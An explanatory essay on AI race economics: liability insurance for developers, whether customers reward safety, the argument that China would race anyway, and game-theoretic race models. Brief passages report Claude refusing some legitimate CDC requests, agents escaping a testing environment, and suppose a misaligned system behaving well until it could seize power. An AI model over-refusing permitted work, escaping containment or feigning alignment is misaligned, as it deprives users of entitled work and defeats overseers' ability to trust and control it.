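An insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, exclude certain dangers from a policy, or refuse coverage. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power stations, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums on the results. Car insurers fund a research institute that publishes crash ratings. Cyber insurers often require customers to protect their accounts with more than a password.

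An insurer needs records of past losses to set a price, and hardly any exist for new AI systems. It also needs losses that don't all happen at once. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, it expects to pay $10 million a year, and the total exceeds $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the expected payout is still $10 million a year, but the insurer has a 1 percent chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

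Insurers can sometimes price rare disasters without much data. Trout notes that the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks of 2017 together caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the September 11 attacks and the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic. People have already thought of AI catastrophe, so it may be closer to the cyberattacks, but it could be far larger.

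### Insurers are backing away

Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their policies. They were preparing to do so in August, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies for professional errors, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to help insurers price AI risk, said in an interview that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

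Developers also have trouble buying enough cover. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, people familiar with OpenAI's policy said in 2025 that it covered up to $300 million of emerging AI risks, while another person said the figure was much lower. All agreed that it fell far short of the company's potential losses. In the same article, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

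Other companies, including Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo, sell cover for specific AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, also publishes a safety standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in 2026, plans to monitor its clients' agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026)). Trout found in 2025 that such products covered only small and medium accidents that harm customers.

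Insurance exclusions give a rich developer more reason to be careful, because it has to bear its own losses. They have the opposite effect on a poor developer, which is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it would owe) and has no insurer inspecting it.

### Making developers buy insurance

Trout proposes a law requiring only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophic risks. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and insurers couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Otherwise the largest developers would insure themselves, and no outsider would check their work.

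Insurers wouldn't offer this much cover voluntarily. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects that a few might sell several hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 percent of the insured amount each year, and that the market would fail at much more than $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. If developers didn't form one, the government would force insurers to cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

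A mutual could employ the developers' engineers and share the cost of safety research, but it could also bring back the incentive to be careless. Suppose five developers share every loss equally. A developer that skips the test in the first example then adds only a fifth of 20, or 4, to its own costs, the same as if it were judgment-proof. To prevent this, the mutual would have to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Trout argues that mutuals are good at this because members know the business and put pressure on one another. AI developers might be less willing to let their competitors inspect them.

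Premiums alone probably wouldn't slow a leading developer much. At a premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. If the insurer halved the premium for a developer that delayed its releases, the developer would save $100 million a year, less than Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on computing power each day in the third quarter of 2026. If the law made it illegal to operate without cover, an insurer could have much more influence by refusing to cover a dangerous system.

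Some writers propose a government backstop for losses beyond what a mutual could pay, modelled on the one for American nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI catastrophes and suggests that the government could demand security measures or premiums in return. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also draws on nuclear insurance and argues that private insurers alone can't cover losses on that scale.

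A backstop could also speed up a race, though. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the nuclear scheme made investment in power stations worthwhile. An AI developer protected from the largest losses may likewise build more, unless the government charges it for the risk. Some supporters of AI insurance want it to encourage growth. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to build an insurance market that would speed up AI adoption.

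Critics of compulsory insurance doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff base this objection on the record of cyber insurance. Trout replies that insurers could still base premiums on the size of a company's operations and the industries it serves. Such pricing would make widespread deployment more expensive, but a developer that skipped the safety test would pay the same premium as one that ran it.

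## Whether buyers reward safety

Customers can punish a careless developer by buying from someone else, without waiting for a court or an insurer to act. If enough of them did, competition would make developers more careful.

Anthropic calls this hope a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the aim as proving that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and making safety "something on which AI companies compete". His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued that customers will reward safety in a WIRED interview, *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared publishing a model's failures to publishing crash tests. Footage of a dummy flying through a windscreen is alarming, but it can help sell the car if the carmaker then fixes the problem. She sees no reason for a business to switch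 to a model that invents more facts and produces more harmful content.

Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about unpredictable behaviour and made-up facts. But in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he said Anthropic makes commercial pressure "even harder for ourselves" by doing more safety work than other companies. Both statements can be true if customers pay for some of that work but not the rest.

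### Safety for the buyer and safety for everyone else

Allan Dafoe, who worked on the 2022 models of safety and performance, responded to a reader's objection that people pay extra for safe cars and baby products. He agreed that competition encourages safety when safety helps a company win. But he had meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than of a customer choosing a product. He suggested thinking of "safety" as what remains after setting aside everything that also improves performance.

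On this view, markets reward precautions that protect the buyer, and the market protects other people only when those precautions happen to cover them too. For example, a test that stops an AI agent from deleting its user's files may also stop it from deleting a stranger's.

Customers may buy a product even if they dislike the harm it does to others. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a noisy bakery that sells cheaper bread. Everyone in town might prefer quiet bakeries, but one person's purchase makes almost no difference to the noise, so each person buys from the noisy one.

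Buyers can make AI safer only if they can see how safe a system is, care about its safety, have alternatives to choose from, and bear the harm themselves.

### Can buyers tell which system is safe?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know more than buyers, using the example of second-hand cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car (a "lemon") offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

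Something similar can happen to safety testing. Suppose a business would pay 60 for an AI agent that its developer tested hastily and 100 for one tested thoroughly, because the second is less likely to leak the business's data. Thorough testing costs 25 per customer. If customers can tell the agents apart, thorough testing raises the price by 40, so the developer profits from it. If they can't, a developer that tests thoroughly spends 25 and gets the same price as one that doesn't. Developers therefore stop testing thoroughly, and customers, who expect this, pay only 60.

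An audit can solve the problem if it is good enough. If an auditor charges 10 and makes no mistakes, a developer that tests its agent thoroughly keeps 65 after paying for the testing and the audit, compared with 60 for a hastily tested agent sold without an audit. But suppose the auditor also passes half of the hastily tested agents, and those that fail still sell for 60. A developer that skips the thorough testing but pays for the audit then keeps 70 on average, so a certificate is no longer good evidence of thorough testing. With these numbers, the auditor has to catch at least 62.5 percent of hastily tested agents to remove the advantage of skipping the testing.

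Now suppose the testing protects strangers instead of the customer. A customer who cares only about its own losses would pay 60 for either agent, even after a perfect audit.

Large customers can do some of the checking themselves. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 Claude received the government's highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified information. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before approving it for operations. The tests include giving the model prompts that resemble real work and comparing its behaviour with human responses.

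Few customers can do this, so most have to rely on what developers and outside testers publish. In Virginia, the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that legislation was needed to close the information gap between AI companies, the public and independent researchers. In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Insurers could also assess companies, if they can tell careful ones from careless ones.

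Published ratings already cover some dangers to the public. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven AI companies on their preparations against extreme risks. Anthropic came first with a D, and five of the seven got an F (grades reproduced in Grey and Segerie, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). These grades make a danger easier to see, but they give a business that wants help with its bookkeeping little reason to switch suppliers.

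Companies may also prefer not to mention safety. According to an article in Fortune (2026), airlines kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might remind people of crashes. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, the industry stopped advertising itself as "safe". Flying still became very safe, under regulators who set standards for every airline. An industry can become safe without competing for customers on safety, but it then needs another source of pressure, such as regulation.

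### What buyers will pay for

Experiments suggest that people will pay to protect their own data. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked each participant to make six choices between hypothetical subscriptions that differed in price and privacy. From these choices, the researchers calculated how much people would pay each month to avoid three practices:

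| Practice | Payment to avoid it |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers read the user's conversations | $11.20 |
| Answers contain sponsored content | $6.46 |
| The company trains its model on the user's conversations | $2.97 |

Price still mattered a great deal. Participants named it as the main reason for 38 percent of their choices.

In another experiment, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people could bid for a label guaranteeing that their data wouldn't leak. The average bid was close to the label's economic value to them, and people who used personalised AI bid more than that. But the label removed all doubt about leaks, which a real certificate can't do, so demand for real certificates may be weaker.

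General trust in AI seems to affect sales more than prices. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay for an AI agent, but among those who would pay something, trust had no significant effect on the amount. A developer with a good reputation may therefore have to recover the cost of its safety work by attracting more customers, since it can't count on charging each of them more. People can also trust a system that isn't trustworthy.

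Daniela Amodei's example, a model that invents fewer facts, is harder to test. Fortune says Anthropic has established itself as "the AI company for business", which fits her claim that reliability sells. But businesses may have chosen Claude because it writes good code, and the same article warns that leads on performance rankings can disappear overnight. Anthropic's growth therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reliability. A fair test would compare sales of two equally capable models that cost the same but differ in how often they invent facts.

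People don't always want to be protected, even from harm to themselves. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of its customers bought them. In 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's limits for adults and allow erotic content and more emotional relationships. The Decision Lab's *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator* notes that OpenAI had previously banned these features because they might create unhealthy attachments. Demand pushed OpenAI towards fewer safeguards, even though its customers would bear much of any harm.

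### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The Defense Department tested Claude carefully for its own purposes but objected to limits that mostly protected other people. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, saying Claude wasn't safe for either. The ban on autonomous warfare also helped protect American troops, since unreliable weapons could endanger them.

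On February 24 Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and said that no military contractor could do business with it.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the department had accepted limits similar to Anthropic's. Amodei reportedly told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". It is therefore unclear to what extent the department avoided safety limits by changing suppliers.

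The dispute quickly affected Anthropic's other business. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures remained in place.

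Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law Hegseth had used. The department remained free to choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports a 2–1 vote. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude so that it wouldn't do work the department considered necessary.

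Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept the Department of War's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to the rehearing.

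The government took its business elsewhere and also used its legal powers to drive away other customers. But its first step was ordinary bargaining, and it shows how a buyer can weaken a race to the top. When one developer refuses a buyer's terms, a less restrictive rival can win the business. The department didn't persuade Anthropic to drop its last two limits, but it could turn to such a rival instead.

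### The public takes Anthropic's side

Many consumers reacted in the opposite way. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) estimates that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a single day, on February 28. Claude reached the top of the American App Store, and on March 2 its American downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

These users objected to what the department might do to other people with AI, not to a fault in the product, so the bakery example is too pessimistic about some customers. But switching chatbots is easy, and the movement was small compared with OpenAI's existing business. ChatGPT had only 2 percent fewer daily American users than the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) cites the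 analytics company Similarweb, which cautioned that a broader interest in AI may explain part of Claude's rise. Downloads of Google's Gemini also grew unusually fast, although Google wasn't part of the dispute.

That February, Anthropic also weakened a promise more closely tied to catastrophic risk. In 2023 it had said it would delay potentially dangerous AI development. Purnell reports in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* that the company would no longer do so if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Claude's popularity surged anyway. A public quarrel about weapons and surveillance is much easier for customers to follow than a policy change about future models.

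### Which harms buyers can reduce

Customers have the most influence over unreliable agents and data leaks. A business whose agent deletes its records suffers the loss, usually finds out, and can hire a different agent for the next job. *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites an AI company whose chief executive responded to complaints one Sunday by promising some fixes that day. Once one company has a fix, its rivals face pressure to match it. For harms like these, more competitors can make AI safer, because unhappy customers have more alternatives. Race models, in which customers don't reward a developer for safety, usually give the opposite result.

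Even then, improvement can be slow and uneven. According to the same post, Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and pressure to be safer does not guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. Some customers, like the Defense Department, will also prefer a developer with fewer limits.

Buyers have less reason to pay for protection against misuse. A filter that stops criminals from learning how to make a biological weapon protects the public, but a legitimate customer notices it mainly when it blocks a harmless question. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to arrange for the agency's work to go through. A careful developer can reduce such errors, but customers reward fewer refusals whether or not the filter still stops criminals.

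Loss of control is the hardest risk for buyers to discourage, because a misaligned system that behaved well until it could seize power would seem reliable to every customer, and might be the best product on the market. After a successful takeover, customers could not switch to another developer. Some earlier warning signs would matter to buyers, such as the agents that broke out of OpenAI's testing environment in July 2026, since few businesses want an agent that attacks other companies while working for them. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to correct misbehaviour that customers can notice, but much less commercial reason to spend months looking for misbehaviour that no customer would see before it was too late.

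## The objection that foreign rivals would race anyway

Courts, insurers and customers can make rushed releases less profitable, but mostly within their own country. Suppose Congress required every American developer to test each new model for an extra year. No American company would lose ground to another, so most of the commercial pressure to release early would disappear. Chinese developers would continue as before, and if they were less than a year behind, they would take the lead before the tests were finished. The world would still face a dangerous system, perhaps from a less careful developer, and the United States would have lost much of its influence over what happened next.

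American officials make this argument regularly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes industry groups, which tend to mention China when a proposed rule would restrain American companies. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, the head of one trade group called the ban "important in the race against China".

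The premise that foreign rivals would race anyway is separate from the commercial one and needs its own evidence. The commercial premise is about companies that seek profit under the same laws, while the foreign one is about governments that seek security and power with no law above them. Fierce competition between OpenAI and Google is little evidence of what the Chinese government would do if both companies slowed down. The foreign premise could be true even if the United States had only one developer.

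The objection also combines two complaints about restraint. One is that restraint is futile, because China would deploy something just as dangerous. The other is that it puts the country that holds back at a disadvantage, because China would deploy something that works and gain power from it. Both can have some force if nobody knows whether the Chinese system would be safe, but the more likely that system is to cause a disaster, the less China would stand to gain by deploying it first.

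In its strongest form, the objection makes four claims:

- China is close enough behind to take the lead.
- It is racing towards the same goal.
- Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.
- Nobody can persuade China to slow down, or check that it has.

### How close is China?

In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which adds that the gap may be widening as American companies use AI to build their next models.

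Later evidence is mixed. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, and on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the US-China gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

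If the best model scores 97 on a test and its rival scores 94, the rival is about 3 percent behind, but its developer may need nine months to gain those three points. Months are the more useful measure here because they indicate how long one country could slow down before the other caught up. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, an eight-month lead would last 16 months.

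That calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but some of it does. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. If American developers slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy. If this cut Chinese progress by a hypothetical quarter, the same eight-month lead would last 32 months. Any reduction in Chinese progress would weaken the claim that China would race on regardless.

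American policy also affects the gap. According to The Decoder, Anthropic forecasts a 12- to 24-month lead if the United States closes loopholes in its controls on chips and cloud computing and cracks down on distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies these measures would hurt, so its forecast warrants some caution.

### Is it the same race?

American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build the most advanced AI. Chinese companies, short of the best chips, have instead released dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology, according to DW. A country that mainly wants cheap, widely used AI isn't obviously racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

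But the shortage of chips may explain this better than any difference in ambition. Kimi K3 is by far the largest downloadable model, nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

China also has many AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes "a rotating cast of dozens", and with that many, it is more likely that at least one will be reckless. But the Chinese government could order a company to stop, so the premise that foreign rivals would race anyway depends on what Beijing would allow. Wu's plans are only indirect evidence of that.

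### What being first is worth

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a shift in American concern after 2022, from misuse of AI in general to China reaching AGI first and gaining "unspecified advantages". Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that those advantages would be small and temporary. Military AI has no finish line like the moon landing, which ended the space race.

Discoveries also spread to rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but rivals could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, but Arbel and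 Tokson attribute those to factories and manufacturing skills that are much harder to copy than an algorithm. A country that wanted a permanent lead in AI would have to conquer its rival or destroy the rival's ability to do research, and a rival that saw this coming might strike first.

If secrets last only a few months, coming second is a small disadvantage, which answers the objection that restraint gives up too much. Critics could still object that restraint is futile, because a dangerous method would leak as fast as a useful one.

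Arbel and Tokson are less convincing about AI that improves itself. They say that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began improving themselves, unless the returns were exponential. They doubt that returns would be exponential, because progress usually slows and would run into limits on hardware and electricity. But this is a forecast, and their claim that competitors would catch up depends on it. If capability doubled every four months, a country eight months behind would have a quarter of the leader's capability, and it would still have a quarter after its own systems began improving themselves. Even a lead that lasted only months could give the leader time to do something irreversible. Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but reply that it would be "collective suicide with extra steps" to deploy it before anyone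 can align it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't obviously outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh them all.

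Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, grants that countries are competing and examines whether scrapping safety rules would help one of them win. Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects its three assumptions:

- The lead will last. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. This is a percentage on benchmarks, though, so the gap in months may have shrunk much less.
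- Rules slow developers down. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD.
- Winning without rules makes a country safer. Abiri expects unregulated AI to help adversaries spread propaganda, then to put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

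The argument that regulation need not hurt competitiveness works well for some rules. A duty to report accidents hardly slows anyone, so fear of China is no reason to oppose it. But a compulsory slowdown delays development by design, and the success of electric cars can't show that developers can spare the time.

### Can anyone persuade Beijing, or check?

When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's commerce ministry described his essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". In the essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back. This objection concerns the terms of the proposal,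 so it leaves open whether Beijing would accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally.

The reaction also illustrates what Arbel and Tokson call a security dilemma, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive measures for aggression. They warn that talk of a race can create one, because each country then treats the other's spending as evidence that it must spend more.

The American and Chinese governments do talk to each other about AI. Before a meeting in September, the Center for American Progress argued that recent incidents with rogue AI had created an opening to discuss loss of control and the speed of development, though it didn't expect a treaty. In November Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be some evidence against the claim that Beijing will agree to nothing, though it wouldn't slow development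 in either country.

Verification is harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council doubts that there is enough time to arrange this. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys possible methods, including some that one country could use without the other's help. The checks wouldn't have to be instant, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, pacing can survive months of undetected cheating if the danger is great enough.

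### A model in which a moratorium can pay

Roussel and colleagues examine the objection with a model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and both states lose $C$ in a catastrophe. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is less likely to win, but causes no catastrophe if it does.

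If both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}},$$

where $\Delta$ is its advantage in capability and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^{0.15/\sigma}$, or about 4.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.1.

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.1, the two states are level, and the winner takes everything ($W = 1$). A racing state then beats a pausing one 82 percent of the time. If the rival pauses, a state that races raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent. If the rival races, joining in raises it only from 12.3 to 15 percent. A state therefore needs to fear catastrophe much more to pause alone than to pause together with its rival. Their formulas give these outcomes for different values of $C$:

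| Leader's advantage ($\Delta$) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The column headed "Both race or both pause" describes an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on trust. When the states are level and the prize for winning is smaller ($W = 0.7$), the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling $\sigma$ instead of shrinking the prize lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would win.

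Governments' decisions depend on their own estimates of $C$, which Roussel and colleagues argue are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order. Public concern has lasted better. In an October 2026 poll cited by josefely, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But most of this evidence is Western, and a stable moratorium usually needs both governments to be worried.

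### A model in which fear of catastrophe doesn't help

Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, whose "suicide region" came up earlier, the first state to deploy (the leader) and the other state (the follower) receive

$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \quad \text{and} \quad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

$V$ is the value of a safe system, $\pi$ the probability that it is safe, $S$ the follower's share of the value, $I$ the investment and $D$ the loss that each state suffers in a disaster. The term $(1-\pi)D$ is in both payoffs, so a worse disaster doesn't stop either state from going first. Tan concludes that smaller disasters won't slow the race by serving as warnings, and that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work.

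Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much the outcome of waiting matters. A state that doesn't launch a nuclear attack keeps the peace, worth 0, so it compares $L$ with 0 instead of with $F$. With the earlier investment of 1, even odds of success and loss of 100, the prize needed to justify going first rises from 2 to 102. Fear of disaster deters an attack here because waiting doesn't make the rival attack.

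$D$ also matters again if the rival is merely slower, because its system has longer to become safe. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50 percent now and halves every two years. Deploying a system worth 10 today has an expected payoff of −46, as before. A rival eight months behind would deploy at a risk of about 40 percent, so letting it deploy first has an expected payoff of −40. Waiting almost eight months and deploying just before the rival is better than either, with an expected payoff of −35. This assumes that the leader can see how far behind its rival is, and that the rival doesn't gamble on an even less safe system to catch up.

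A state's own restraint can reduce the risk in the moratorium model, even against a racing rival, but not in Tan's model. "Pausing" in the moratorium model means developing with perfect safety at a handicap, and a pausing state that started level still wins 18 percent of the time. If pausing meant building nothing, the racing rival would be certain to win, the risk would be 15 percent whatever the other state did, and $C$ would cancel just as $D$ does. A state would then never pause alone, however bad the catastrophe. It could still prefer to pause if its rival did too, but Tan's model doesn't include that choice because it treats the rival's acceleration as given.

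Tan's remedies would also need some agreement between the rivals. In one, each state posts collateral before deploying and loses the money if it deploys without a safety certificate. The ideal amount is $2D$, because the disaster hurts both states, but Tan admits that nobody could pay that much. Smaller sums would help, but someone with authority over both states would have to hold the money.

### Is a domestic slowdown enough?

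Amodei and the AI Futures Project both take the Chinese threat seriously, but they disagree about how much time safety requires. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. His plan puts coordination among democracies before coordination with authoritarian governments, though he says the steps needn't happen in strict order. Lifland thinks Amodei believes a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary.

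Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent if developers go ahead immediately, and safety research halves this risk at regular intervals.

| Time for the risk to halve | Risk after 8 months | Risk after 2 years | Risk after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 1 year | 31% | 13% | 0.05% |
| 2 years | 40% | 25% | 1.6% |

The present lead is roughly eight months, and Anthropic expects tighter controls to give a lead of two years at most. If research works as quickly as in the top row, a country could get most of the benefit without a deal. In the bottom row, using the whole lead for safety would leave a 40 percent risk. Nobody knows which row is closest, and progress may not be steady.

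The United States could adopt some of Amodei's proposals without China's agreement and probably stay ahead, because the delay would be shorter than its existing lead. For example, he suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of about 3.5 to 5 months, if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement.

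Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, but Chinese critics objected to such controls in Amodei's plan, so tightening them could make a deal harder to reach. The controls make more sense if a year or two is enough than if the world needs ten years.

Lifland's plan to pause first and then negotiate would directly test the premise that foreign rivals would race anyway. If the premise proved true, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. The attempt would shorten the American lead, and six months of talks during a complete American halt could use up six of its eight months if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

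## How people and companies behave in a race

In race models, developers work out which choice has the highest payoff and make it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports how people behaved in a simplified AI race played for small sums of money. The researchers recruited 471 people online, put them in pairs and told them to act as companies competing for "technological supremacy". Many people timed out or failed a test of the rules, so the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

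### The rules and what they reward

In every round, both players choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing what the other will do. A safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moves them 1.5 steps. The players split a round prize of 4 points in proportion to their speed, and safe development costs 1 point. Two safe players therefore get 1 point each, and two unsafe players get 2 each. If they choose differently, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

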